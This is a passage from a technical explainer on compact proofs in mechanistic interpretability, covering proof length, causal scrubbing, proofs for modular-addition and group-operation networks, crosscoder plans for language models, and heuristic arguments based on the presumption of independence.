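When all the strategies are pooled, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds. Gross and colleagues call this an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Their explanation is that a shorter proof compresses the network's behaviour more, and compression loses something unless the network is exactly as simple as the interpretation. So neither the length of a proof nor the tightness of its bound can grade an explanation by itself, since the 0% proof is the shortest and brute force gives the tightest bound, but neither requires any understanding.

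Filan suggested combining proved accuracy and proof length into one score. On a graph of accuracy against length, one could compare the area between the baseline of no understanding and the proofs with the area still above the proofs. Gross objected that much of the remaining area may be out of reach for any proof. For instance, he thinks that with only enough computation to run the network once, the best anyone can do is run it on one input. The fair comparison would be with the best possible proofs, and nobody knows how good those are.

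Gross prefers to score faithfulness and depth separately, with depth measured by how proof length grows. The number of steps in a brute-force proof is roughly the number of weights times the number of inputs. Ideally it would be the number of weights plus the number of inputs, which is about what it takes to look at everything once. With a million weights and a million inputs, brute force takes about a trillion steps, and the ideal proof would take about two million.

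At that point, he said, most of the remaining work is showing that the explanation fits this particular network. This is already true of the small networks he and his collaborators have studied. It takes very little computation to work out how well an idealised version of the network would do, and nearly all of the proof deals with how the real network differs from it. Proof length therefore mostly measures how hard it is to show that an explanation fits.

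### Compressing the work instead of the network

A compact proof compresses the record of running the network on every input, not the network itself. A list of the four-number network's 8,320 weights is already a short and complete description of it, but having that list doesn't reduce the 140 trillion FLOPs the brute-force proof takes.

A longer description can even require less computation. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to re-express a model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Gross told Filan that rebuilding a network in this style could make it much bigger but reduce the computation for each input, because most of the network would be inactive at any moment.

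The same is true of some models that nobody has interpreted. DeepSeek-V3, a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has more than 600 billion weights but uses only a fraction of them on each input. Gross estimated that even a brute-force proof about it would be about as long as one for a 40-billion-weight model. This doesn't mean that anyone understands DeepSeek-V3 better, so proof length is evidence about understanding only when compared with the length of the brute-force proof for the same network.

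### Why not use causal scrubbing?

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and others introduced in 2022, is a kind of ablation that randomises everything in a network except the parts that, according to an explanation, produce some behaviour. If the behaviour persists, the explanation counts as faithful. Gross wanted a score that people could not game, and he gave Filan several examples of empty explanations that can do well on causal scrubbing.

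An explanation that includes the whole network leaves nothing to randomise, so the behaviour survives perfectly. Preferring explanations with fewer components helps only if every explanation has to divide up the computation exactly as the network does. Otherwise, someone can propose an explanation with a single component that runs the whole network.

Filan suggested scoring an explanation by the length of its description, as if compressing it into a zip file. Gross replied with the example of a network that finds the largest number perfectly. "It computes the maximum" is a very short description that predicts every output, but it doesn't explain how the network finds it. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers have found that networks trained alike can implement different algorithms. The same description of behaviour could be true of all of them.

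Both explanations do badly when judged by proof length. If the explanation is the whole network, the only way to prove anything from it is to run the network on every input. If the explanation is "it computes the maximum", the proof still has to show that these particular weights compute it. The phrase doesn't help with that, so the proof is again brute force.

Gross still thinks highly of causal scrubbing as a measure of faithfulness. He expects a probabilistic version of compact proofs to look much like it, with an added penalty for the computation needed to check the explanation against the network and to work out what the explanation predicts. Filan pointed out that researchers using causal scrubbing have found that some of their explanations held up less well than they had thought.

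Compact proofs are more demanding still. Gross said that, judged by them, current interpretability work is "horrible", because it produces either proofs that do only a little better than brute force or bounds that are barely non-vacuous. He compared the problem to explaining how a person grows. A normal explanation describes the processes that cause growth, but a proof would also have to show that nothing in the body acts like a poison, even in tiny doses. Interpretability researchers spend little time ruling out such interference, though Gross thinks they do well at discovering how a network could do something interesting.

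So when a bound is weak, the explanation may be wrong, or it may be right about the main mechanism but leave out everything that could interfere with it. Gross and colleagues tend to treat weak bounds as a sign of gaps in understanding, but they also speculate that there is often no short explanation of why a network's small errors don't build up. If that is right, a proof could be long or its bound weak even when researchers have found all the structure there is.

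### Proof length and the philosophy of explanation

*Evaluating Explanations* compares compact proofs with three other interpretability methods: clustering, sparse autoencoders and causal circuit analysis, which traces the components that cause a behaviour. It uses criteria from the philosophy of science, including how well an explanation fits the data, how simple it is and whether it holds for new data. The paper concludes that compact proofs are promising because they take many of these criteria into account.

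One of the criteria is that a good explanation should be hard to vary. The paper defines this with a score:

> score = log(accuracy) − complexity

Accuracy here means the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise its score, which trades accuracy against complexity. A compact proof involves a similar trade-off, with the tightness of the bound in place of accuracy and the amount of computation in place of complexity.

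The resemblance is loose, however. The paper considers three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation refers to, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. All three measure the size of the explanation but not the work of checking it. "It computes the maximum" would look very simple by any of them. The paper lists a clear definition of simplicity among the most useful next steps for researchers. The paper's verdict is also not entirely independent, since Louis Jaburi, one of its two authors, contributed the text of one of the proofs in the 2024 paper.

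Its companion, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), explains why a proof may not be an explanation in the ordinary sense. A step-by-step record of a network's computation on one input is a formal proof of its output on that input. Such a record exists for every network, but it is usually too long and gives too little insight to be a good explanation.

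Gross and colleagues would agree about brute force, which is a collection of such records. But a short proof can also fail to explain. In the sub-cubic proofs, a reader can check every entry in the table of minimum gaps without learning why it has that value.

It is hard to judge how well proof length measures understanding without another measure to compare it with. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers still have no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". A more practical test would be to check whether proofs can distinguish between competing explanations of the same network. *Evaluating Explanations* opens with a suitable case, in which two teams studied the same algorithmic task and published seemingly valid explanations of the same model that proposed incompatible mechanisms.

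## Has the method worked beyond one attention layer?

The method has worked in part. Gross and other researchers have proved results about small networks with an MLP, which the Max-of-K networks lacked. They have not yet produced a useful bound for a network with several layers or for any language model.

The MLP was the obvious next step because, as Gross told Filan, the non-linear parts of a network seem to be the hardest to compress. Ten 100-by-100 matrices multiplied together give one 100-by-100 matrix, so 10,000 numbers describe the whole stack. With a non-linear function between the matrices, describing the stack takes all 100,000. In the networks below, that function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

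Two 2024 papers co-authored by Gross studied ReLU networks trained on small mathematical tasks. One network has its attention proportions fixed in advance, and the other has no attention. The papers therefore test whether the method works on an MLP, but not whether it works on an MLP combined with learned attention.

### Modular addition and boxes under a curve

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that add two numbers modulo 59, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. The networks have 59² = 3,481 possible inputs. They are one-layer transformers with 512 MLP neurons, and their attention gives each of the two numbers a fixed weight of one half.

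Earlier researchers had worked out most of the algorithm. The network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. It stores the number *a* as cos(*ka*) and sin(*ka*), where *k* is 2π/59 times a whole number called the frequency. The network the team examined most closely uses four frequencies: 12, 18, 21 and 22. Attention averages the points for *a* and *b*, and the average lies along the angle halfway between them, *k*(*a* + *b*)/2. The MLP doubles that angle. Each possible answer *c* then gets a logit proportional to cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is the right answer. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, who called this the "pizza" algorithm, had confirmed that the MLP doubles the angle by running it on every input, but they had not explained how it does so.

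Yip and colleagues found that almost every neuron works with one main frequency and has its own angle, φ. The angle that governs the neuron's effect on the output is almost exactly 2φ. For a given frequency, a neuron's contribution to the logit for *c* is a weight multiplied by:

> ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] × cos(*kc* + 2φ)

The angles of the neurons are spread around the whole circle. Adding up the neurons is therefore like estimating the area under a curve by filling it with boxes. Each neuron is one box, with its weight as the width and the expression above as the height. The exact area is:

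> ∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] × cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), for φ from −π to π

This is the logit the algorithm needs, apart from a factor that depends on *a* − *b* and is the same for every neuron with that frequency.

A symmetry argument shows that the formula holds for every input. Let θ = φ + *k*(*a* + *b*)/2. The first part of the expression becomes ReLU[cos θ], which no longer depends on the input, and the second becomes cos(2θ + *k*(*c* − *a* − *b*)). Moving the starting point makes no difference, because one full trip around a circle covers the same angles wherever it begins. The second part can then be expanded:

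> cos(2θ) × cos(*k*(*c* − *a* − *b*)) − sin(2θ) × sin(*k*(*c* − *a* − *b*))

The sin(2θ) term integrates to zero because sin(2θ) is odd and ReLU[cos θ] is even. That leaves cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) multiplied by ⅔, the area under ReLU[cos θ] × cos(2θ). A single integral therefore covers all 3,481 inputs, so the proof doesn't have to check them one at a time.

### How much the boxes can be wrong

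The network has a finite number of neurons, so its boxes only approximate the area, and a proof has to bound the error. Yip and colleagues first split the ReLU as ReLU(*x*) = *x*/2 + |*x*|/2. The *x*/2 part is linear and adds nothing to the integral, so they focus on |*x*|/2.

The curve for that half never has a slope steeper than 2, so if a box takes its height from the curve at φ, the curve at distance *d* from φ differs from the top of the box by at most 2*d*. Adding this up across a box 0.1 wide, with φ in the middle, gives an error of at most 0.005. The limit depends only on the widths of the boxes and the positions of the angles, not on *a*, *b* or *c*, so one sum over the neurons gives a limit that holds for every input. The team adds a second allowance because the output angles are not exactly twice the input angles.

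This makes the proof much shorter. With a width of 128, running the MLP on every input takes about inputs × neurons × width steps, or about 228 million. The ideal proof, which uses each weight and each input only once, would take about 69,000. Once the angles and box widths are known, computing the error limit takes even less work, only a few steps for each neuron and each of the 59 numbers.

The results below are for the closely studied network. The team divided each error by the average size of the integral, so an error of 1 is no better than assuming the integral is always zero.

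| Frequency | Actual error | Proved limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

All four limits are below 1, so they are not vacuous. But they are 10 to 16 times as large as the real errors.

The main reason is that the proof adds up the sizes of the errors and ignores their signs. In a typical box, the curve is above the top on one side and below it on the other, which cancels much of the error. Errors from neighbouring boxes can also cancel, for example where boxes overlap in one place and leave a gap next to it. The boxes are quite uneven. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring angles average 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. Yip and colleagues can see that the errors cancel, but they don't know how to calculate the cancellation without far more work. The same difficulty affects the small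 leftover terms in the Max-of-K proofs.

The team trained 150 more networks to see whether the first was typical. In 100 of the 151, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. Those 100 networks had 358 network-frequency pairs, and the actual errors were below 0.1 in 295 of them. For those 295, the median limit from the box argument, leaving out the allowance for mismatched angles, was 47% of what assuming zero would give. So the interpretation fits most of the networks, and where it fits, the proof usually gives a non-vacuous limit.

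These limits cover only one half of the ReLU at each neuron's main frequency and leave out several smaller contributions to the logits, so they are not bounds on accuracy. One omitted contribution comes from a second frequency, twice the main one, which Yip and colleagues found in most neurons. It raises the right logit in exactly the cases where the factor that depends on *a* − *b* is close to zero and the pizza algorithm barely separates the right answer from the wrong ones. A bound on the whole network would have to include this effect, and would need a quick way to check that the weights match the description in terms of angles and widths. The team outlined both tasks as future work, and noted that the approach is labour-intensive and would need automated tools to be practical.

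### Group operations and two conflicting explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proved accuracy bounds for the group-operation networks that two earlier teams had disagreed about. Their paper, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, was later retitled *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*.

A group is a set of things together with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, such as the numbers 0 to 58 under addition modulo 59. Wu and colleagues mainly used the group S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network takes two rearrangements, *x* and *y*, and must output the single rearrangement *xy* that has the same effect as combining them, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. It has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons.

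Mathematicians can represent each rearrangement as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai and colleagues argued that the network turns its inputs into such matrices, multiplies them using its ReLUs, and converts the result back into a rearrangement. Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the network instead uses cosets, which are equal-sized classes of rearrangements. One class might contain every rearrangement that moves object 2 to position 5. On their account, a neuron is inactive when the answer belongs to its class, and otherwise it activates and pushes the output towards rearrangements outside the class.

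Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices that the network uses rearrange a small set of vectors. In the simplest case for S₅, the set contains five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each rearrangement of five objects rearranges these vectors. The network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors, and it computes its output by summing over all the pairs.

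Changing the input only changes which pair each neuron represents. The sum still includes every pair once, so the total stays the same, just as sliding around the circle left the integral unchanged in modular addition. We can write any candidate answer as *x* *g* *y*, where *g* is another rearrangement inserted between the two inputs. The candidate is right when *g* leaves everything where it is. In a network that follows the description exactly, the logit depends only on *g*, so every input produces the same 120 logits, attached to different answers. The gap between the right answer and the best wrong one is therefore the same for all 14,400 inputs, and running the network once is enough to find it.

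### From an idealised network to the real one

A trained network follows this description only approximately. The proof therefore builds an idealised network that follows it exactly and bounds how far the real network can be from it:

1. The verifier program receives the network's weights and the interpretation, which labels each neuron with its matrices and its vectors. It uses them to build the idealised network.
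2. It runs the idealised network once to find the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one.
3. For every input, it calculates the most that the real network could narrow that gap.
4. It counts an input as correct only if the gap is larger than the possible narrowing.

For example, if the idealised network puts the right answer 10 points ahead on some input, and the real network could narrow that gap by at most 8 points, the real network must also be right on that input. As in the Max-of-K proofs, a wrong interpretation only weakens the bound, here because it makes the idealised network differ greatly from the real one.

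The third step still visits every input but does less work on each than brute force, which calculates all 120 logits for every pair of rearrangements. The proof measures how strongly the hidden neurons respond and how much the response differs between the two networks. It then multiplies these by the size of the output weights and of the differences between them, which it calculates once. The proof's work grows with the square of the number of rearrangements, while brute force's grows with the cube. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average and brute force took 2.20 seconds. This saving is much smaller than the cubic proof's in the Max-of-K experiments.

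Across 100 networks trained on S₅, the average proved accuracy was 50.4%, but the bound was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and close to 0% for roughly half. Wu and colleagues found that another 45 networks did not fit their description. Some were missing neurons for certain pairs of vectors. In others, a vector that should have been the same for all the neurons varied between them. With either fault, changing the input no longer leaves the sum unchanged. For the 55 networks that did fit, the average bound was 91.7%.

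The proofs also produced some non-vacuous bounds for two other groups, but the description fitted fewer networks. It failed for 48% of those trained on the 24 rearrangements of four objects, and for 78% of those trained on A₅, which contains half of the rearrangements in S₅. Neither of the two methods tried for bounding the cross-entropy loss, a score that depends on how confident the network is in its answers, gave a meaningful bound.

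### What the proofs showed about the earlier explanations

Wu and colleagues couldn't get a non-vacuous accuracy bound from either earlier explanation. Chughtai and colleagues had left the ReLU step as a black box, so their explanation did not show how to shorten that part of the proof. For the coset explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a verifier that averaged each neuron's weights within the classes and assumed the worst case for everything the explanation left open. The resulting bound was 0% for every network because, although the idealised networks scored the right answer highest, the possible difference from the real network was always larger than that answer's lead.

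However, the two earlier teams were right about the neurons, since every network that Wu and colleagues examined had both of the properties the teams had described. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have both properties exactly when they come from a set of vectors that the matrices swap around. The earlier explanations did not describe how the neurons work together. The new account also explains why, in Chughtai and colleagues' results, networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix far more often than another of the same size. The common kind needs a set of only five vectors, and therefore 25 neurons, while the rarer kind needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

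Stander and colleagues supported the coset explanation by changing parts of the network and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on networks that add modulo 53. Such a network can't use cosets, because 53 is prime and its group has no smaller groups inside it to form them. The effects were still in the same direction. For example, reversing the sign of one input's internal representation destroyed the network's accuracy, but reversing both signs did no harm. The tests can therefore appear to support the coset explanation even in a network where it is impossible.

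Proofs did better here, because a tight bound requires an explanation that accounts for nearly everything the network does. A bound of 0% is weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues point out that turning an informal explanation into a proof is itself an informal step, and they may have been more pessimistic than necessary when they wrote the coset verifier. The same team also devised the successful explanation and wrote the proofs for both explanations. The proofs give good reason to believe the new explanation for about half of the networks, and they helped the team discover that it didn't fit the rest. They don't rule out that someone could get a useful bound from cosets.

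### A plan for language models

In both papers, people studied the network by hand before writing the proof. For larger models, Gross hoped to do most of the work toward a proof automatically with crosscoders. A transformer carries a running vector for each token from layer to layer. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on these vectors from all the layers at once, so each feature describes something across the whole network.

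Gross described the plan to Filan. The researcher runs the model on a whole dataset and records which features are active on each token, and how strongly. This record becomes part of the proof. Making it is expensive, but that cost doesn't count towards proof length. The verifier then has three things to do:

- It converts the recorded features into the model's final vectors and calculates the accuracy that they imply, which skips all the layers in between.
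- It converts the same features into the model's first vectors and measures how far these are from the real ones.
- It bounds how much that distance, together with any errors in the crosscoder's description of the layers, could change the output.

The third task is the difficult one. Following the error through the network separately for each piece of data would take as much work as running the model on all of them. The proof therefore has to follow each feature separately and combine the results, which works only if the features hardly affect one another. Gross expected that treating every possible interaction as an error and adding them all up would give "horrendous errors". If 100 features are active at once, each has 99 error terms, one for every other active feature, and each term is as large as it would be if that other feature were the strongest.

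Checking pairs of features is a compromise. At each neuron, the proof can identify the strongest active feature and measure how much every other feature adds to it. These additions are small if each neuron responds to only one of the active features at a time. Where three or four features interact, the proof can check larger combinations, but this makes it longer.

Gross estimated that the proof would take roughly as much compute as running the model once for every pair of features, or the number of features squared. A crosscoder with 10,000 features would need about 100 million runs, so the proof would be shorter than brute force only for datasets with more than about 100 million entries. The proof would also cover only the inputs in that dataset, whereas the Max-of-K and group proofs cover every possible input.

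*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (June 2026) gives a formula for the error that arises when features interact in an MLP layer, but it does not bound a model's performance. The researchers still have to derive the corresponding terms for attention and for layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors between steps. They describe a non-vacuous proof as the eventual goal.

As a proof of concept, the paper uses the error term to measure how strongly two features interact. It tries this measure as a training penalty to produce crosscoders whose features interact less, as a tool for exploring features, and as a possible part of a system for detecting unusual behaviour in a model. None of these uses needs a finished proof. A large interaction shows a researcher where describing the features one by one is not enough, even if the total error is far too large to guarantee anything.

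*[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* likewise describes a practical use of crosscoders, an experiment that tracked how the features of TinyStories-33M, a small language model, changed during further training. This model is larger than the networks with proved bounds, but the experiment interpreted it without proving anything about its accuracy.

None of this follow-up work has proved performance bounds for anything larger than toy networks. In 2025, *Evaluating Explanations* listed scaling compact proofs to much larger models as an open problem. One reason it gave was superposition, in which a network stores more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features overlap and add noise. The crosscoder work has since given researchers a way to measure some of the resulting interactions, but they cannot yet keep the total small enough for a useful bound.

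## Why do the proved bounds weaken as the proofs get shorter?

The average accuracy bound falls from 67.5% to 31.6% when the shortest Max-of-K proofs avoid multiplying any of the attention matrices together. The cause is structureless noise, meaning small leftover terms in the weights that follow no known pattern and do almost nothing in practice. A proof still has to limit the harm these terms could do in the worst case, and that limit gets much looser when the proof uses less computation.

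### The leftover part of the attention scores

The token part of the QK circuit is a product of four matrices. The outer two hold the token vectors for the query and key sides (64 by 32 and 32 by 64), and the inner two hold the head's query and key weights (32 by 32 each). Gross told Filan he thinks the network does better with only the large rank-one piece of this product, so by the usual standards of interpretability the remainder does nothing.

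Gross and colleagues avoided multiplying the four matrices out in full by removing the largest rank-one pieces from each, which take little compute to multiply. This leaves a product of four matrices whose entries look like random draws from a bell curve. The proof has to bound the spread within the rows of this product, because that spread is the most the leftovers can shift attention from one token to another.

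In the network the team studied most closely, the true spread is 1.85. The team measured it before the network divides its scores by √32, and on that scale each step from one number to the next adds about 7. The leftovers therefore amount to about a quarter of a step. The proofs have to allow for far more (*v* is the number of tokens and *d* the width):

| How the proof limits the spread | Limit | Growth in cost |
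|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all the leftovers | 1.85 (exact) | *v*²*d* |
| Multiply some, then use the max row-diff trick | 5.67 | *vd*² |
| Use the largest singular value of the whole product | 10.7 | *vd*² |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 | *vd*² |
| Repeat the max row-diff trick through all four matrices | 97 | *vd* |
| Multiply the Frobenius norms of the four matrices | 2,732 | *vd* |

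The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It takes little computation, but here it gives a limit of about 390 steps, even though the numbers only run from 0 to 63.

A limit of 97 is about 14 steps, so the proof can't rule out that the head prefers some number to another that is 13 larger. Only about 40% of the possible sequences have a largest number at least 14 above all the smaller ones, and the network needs more than equal attention to get the answer right. An average bound of 31.6% is therefore roughly what one would expect. The bound that results from this compounding is weak but not vacuous, though Gross and colleagues call it "trivial".

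### Why the worst case is so far from the truth

Call the four leftover matrices *W*, *X*, *Y* and *Z*. The entry of their product in row *r* and column *s* is:

> sum over *i*, *j* and *k* of *W*ᵣᵢ × *X*ᵢⱼ × *Y*ⱼₖ × *Z*ₖₛ

Each of *i*, *j* and *k* runs from 1 to 32, so the entry is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 products. Suppose every product is +1 or −1. If the signs are unrelated, most of the products cancel and the total is typically about √32,768, or 181. A proof that uses only the sizes of the entries has to allow for all the signs agreeing, so its bound is 32,768, about 181 times the typical total.

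The measured gap is smaller, partly because the true spread is itself the most extreme of many thousands of differences. The limit of 97 is about 52 times that spread. But each extra matrix of width 32 makes the gap about 5.7 times larger, because it multiplies the worst case by 32 and the typical total by only √32. At a width of 4,096, each extra matrix would make the gap 64 times larger.

Multiplying the matrices out avoids the problem, because the calculation includes all the cancellation. Filan asked why a proof shouldn't do that, since it takes very little computation compared with running every input. Gross agreed that it wouldn't take too much computation even for large networks. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 4,000, it would take about 10 trillion multiplications, fewer than the brute-force proof needs for the four-number network.

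### What non-linear layers add

This no longer works when there is a ReLU layer between two of the matrices, because they can be multiplied into one only for inputs that activate the same neurons. A layer with 512 neurons has 2⁵¹² conceivable on-off patterns, and a proof that multiplied everything out would need a separate product for each pattern that can occur. Gross agreed with Filan that this is basically the same as running the network on every input.

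The alternative is to carry a limit on the error from layer to layer. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* does this for a proof based on a crosscoder's description of the network:

> error after layer *l* ≤ *K* × (error after layer *l* − 1) + new error in layer *l*

*K* is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. If *K* is 2 in every layer, ten layers can multiply an early error by 1,024. A real error would grow that much only if it pointed in the most sensitive direction at every layer, but the bound must hold even in that case. The paper obtains non-vacuous bounds within a single MLP layer but none for the full model. In their conference slides, Gross and colleagues list suppressing this exponential growth as an open problem.

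*BlockCert* (2025) runs into the same difficulty with real language models. It includes a theorem, checked in the proof language Lean, that limits a transformer's total error based on the errors of its blocks. If no block stretches distances, the limit is the sum of the block errors. Nobody can yet prove that property for every block of a real transformer over all inputs, so the paper assumes it or uses simple estimates of the stretching. It also measures each block's error only on sample inputs, and therefore claims no guarantee for all possible inputs.

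### Is the difficulty fundamental?

ARC thinks the bounds weaken because a proof has to account for every interaction in the network, even those irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Its example is an image-recognition network in which a neuron that detects curves feeds a later curve detector. Any guarantee about the later neuron would require proving that no other neuron acts as an "anti-curve detector" and cancels the signal, whereas interpretability researchers reasonably assume that no such neuron exists unless someone finds one.

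ARC adds that mathematicians often can't prove a lack of structure even when everyone believes there is none. Nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, or that certain cryptographic hash functions behave as if their outputs were random.

The comparison with π is imperfect, because π has infinitely many digits and no finite check could settle the question. A trained network with limited input length has finitely many inputs, so brute force can in principle settle any question about its accuracy. In the Max-of-K network, multiplying out four small matrices proves that the leftovers are harmless. The obstacle is the length of the proof. Hash functions are a closer match, because they are also finite computations that anyone can run, but nobody knows how to analyse them much faster than by trying inputs.

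ARC's other evidence is that the bounds in the Max-of-K experiments weaken as the proofs get shorter. But these are the best proofs that one team found for one task, and tighter proofs of the same length may exist.

Gross is more optimistic, although he has also given reasons to agree with ARC. In a 2024 post about their paper, Gross and colleagues predicted that the difficulty of proving an absence of structure would be a key limitation on scaling proofs, even for well-understood networks. In March 2025, Gross told Filan that he hadn't yet hit anything that seemed "a fundamental total obstacle". His optimism is compatible with ARC's view because his remedies don't require a short worst-case proof about the unmodified trained network, which ARC thinks is out of reach. They either change the network to make a proof easier or allow a small chance that the bound is wrong.

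Some of the apparent noise may also be structure that the researchers missed. A reader of the 2024 post asked what happens if you replace the leftovers with random numbers that have similar statistics. One of the researchers answered that the bound on the noise in the real Max-of-K network was about four standard deviations worse than the bound for random replacements. He suspected that training had favoured accuracy on sequences with large maximums, since those are the most common. In very preliminary tests on modular addition, the results with random replacements fell off about as steeply as the proved bounds did. If that holds up, much of the weakness of those proofs comes from missed structure, and only a narrow range of explanations leaves noise that has no structure but can't be bounded with a short proof. These informal reports from a comment thread are evidence against blaming every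 weak bound on the strictness of proof.

### Training the noise away

Gross's simplest proposal is to fine-tune the network until the useless leftovers are small enough to bound. This could work for the Max-of-K network because the repeated max row-diff trick multiplies one contribution from each matrix. Halving the leftovers in the query and key weights would therefore cut the limit from 97 to about 24, and removing them completely would make the troublesome product zero.

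The leftovers in the token vectors couldn't be removed the same way. The OV circuit needs them to tell 64 tokens apart, since a single direction for size is not enough to copy a number accurately. Gross expects it to be common for a term that is noise for one circuit to be essential to another. In the Max-of-K network, cleaning up the query and key weights, which only set attention, is enough. A larger network would have fewer parts that serve only one purpose.

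The reader who suggested the random replacements also suggested adding random noise to every neuron during both training and use. Any real mechanism would then have to be stronger than the noise, so a researcher could safely treat anything weaker as structureless.

The closest published experiment is the training penalty in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, but it changes the crosscoder, not the language model. In an ordinary crosscoder for TinyStories-Instruct-33M, the strongest feature at a neuron accounts for an average of 30% of the total size of the features' contributions there. The penalty raised this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss, and to 80% with an increase of about 20%.

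The researchers also tested giving each neuron in the model's second layer only its strongest feature. With a moderate penalty, the crosscoder kept 63% of the performance it had with all its features, compared with 10% without the penalty. This makes it safer for a proof to follow one feature at a time. The trade-off looked similar across Pythia language models spanning three orders of magnitude in size. But Gross had told Filan that he expected bounds on a whole model to be vacuous unless the crosscoder had nearly as many features as the dataset had entries.

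### Replacing randomness with a rule

Gross suggested derandomisation for noise that a network needs. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a network can store many features with little interference. But confirming this means comparing every pair, and 10,000 vectors have about 50 million pairs. Gross said that a much faster check would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science. He suggested instead choosing the vectors by a systematic rule that limits their overlap, so that the proof only has to confirm that the network follows the rule.

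The modular-addition networks, whose neurons act like unevenly spaced boxes under a curve, are a simple case where derandomisation might help. Evenly spaced boxes of equal width would give a smaller bound on the error and take less work to describe. However, someone would have to rebuild or retrain the network to have such boxes without damaging it, and Gross described derandomisation to Filan as an idea he had not tested.

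### Checking a sample of the entries

Filan proposed calculating a random sample of the entries in the matrix product and inferring from them that the rest are small too. Because the checker would pick the entries at random, the argument would hold even if someone had chosen the weights maliciously, unlike an argument that assumes the weights themselves are random.

The calculation takes little compute because it avoids multiplying whole matrices together. Multiplying one row of the first leftover matrix by the other three in turn gives a full row of the product in 4,096 multiplications. The whole product takes 64 times as many. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one could check 300 random rows, or 0.6% of them. If the spread were small in all 300, one could be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the rows had a larger spread.

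That may be enough for a bound on average accuracy, since each row concerns only one query token. It would do little to rule out rare failures, because 1% of the rows is still 500 tokens. It is also unclear how to combine samples from different paths through a network when the paths share matrices. Gross called the approach great and was looking for someone to work on it with him, but he hadn't worked out the details or what bounds it would give.

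### Proving something narrower

A proof can also limit the worst case by covering fewer inputs. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) take an observation about a transformer's attention on one input, such as which few tokens receive the most attention, and prove that it holds for every input within a bounded distance of that input.

Their method passes a whole set of possible vectors through the transformer's blocks while exactly preserving the facts that attention proportions add up to one and that layer normalisation gives vectors whose entries average zero. This excludes some impossible worst cases that a cruder bound would have to include. But a certificate that covers only inputs near a given one does not bound accuracy over all inputs, and it is close to the local robustness results that compact proofs were meant to go beyond.

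## How does a heuristic argument estimate what a proof would have to bound?

The remedies in the previous section all keep some kind of guarantee, but a heuristic argument does not. For the sum of 32,768 products described there, it would assume that the products' signs are unrelated instead of allowing for the worst case. This gives an estimate of zero, with a typical error of about 181.

### The presumption of independence

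Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, state the principle behind this. Suppose you have estimates for the averages of two quantities, X and Y, and know nothing about how they are related. Your default estimate for the average of their product should then be the product of their averages:

> E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y]

For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. Mathematicians had long reasoned this way informally, and the three researchers credit a 2012 blog post by Terence Tao with an almost identical statement of the principle. Their paper adds the problem of making such reasoning as precise as proof.

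Its main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. A random whole number up to *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" were unrelated, both would hold with probability about 1/(ln *N*)². That gives about *N*/(ln *N*)² pairs up to *N*, which grows without limit as *N* increases.

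The two events are in fact related, and each relation that someone notices changes the estimate. If *x* is an odd prime, *x* + 2 is also odd, which doubles the estimate. The probability that neither of two unrelated numbers is a multiple of 3 is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but for *x* and *x* + 2 it is only 1/3, which cuts the estimate by a quarter. Divisibility by 5 removes a sixteenth of what remains. Together, the corrections for all the primes raise the original estimate by about 30%, which agrees with the counts mathematicians have made.

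A relation between the two numbers can also overturn the estimate. For pairs (*x*, *x* + 1), the same first calculation gives a 100% probability that infinitely many pairs are both prime. But one number in every such pair is even, so (2, 3) is the only pair of primes. Christiano and his co-authors call arguments like this defeasible, meaning that a new consideration can overturn them.

A heuristic estimate can be wrong because of ordinary chance or because everyone has overlooked a relation. Between 10,000 and 10,100, for example, the first calculation predicts about one pair of twin primes, and finding none would not be surprising. The probabilities in a heuristic argument account for this kind of chance but not for an overlooked relation, so even an estimate of 100% can be completely wrong.

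### What a heuristic estimator should do

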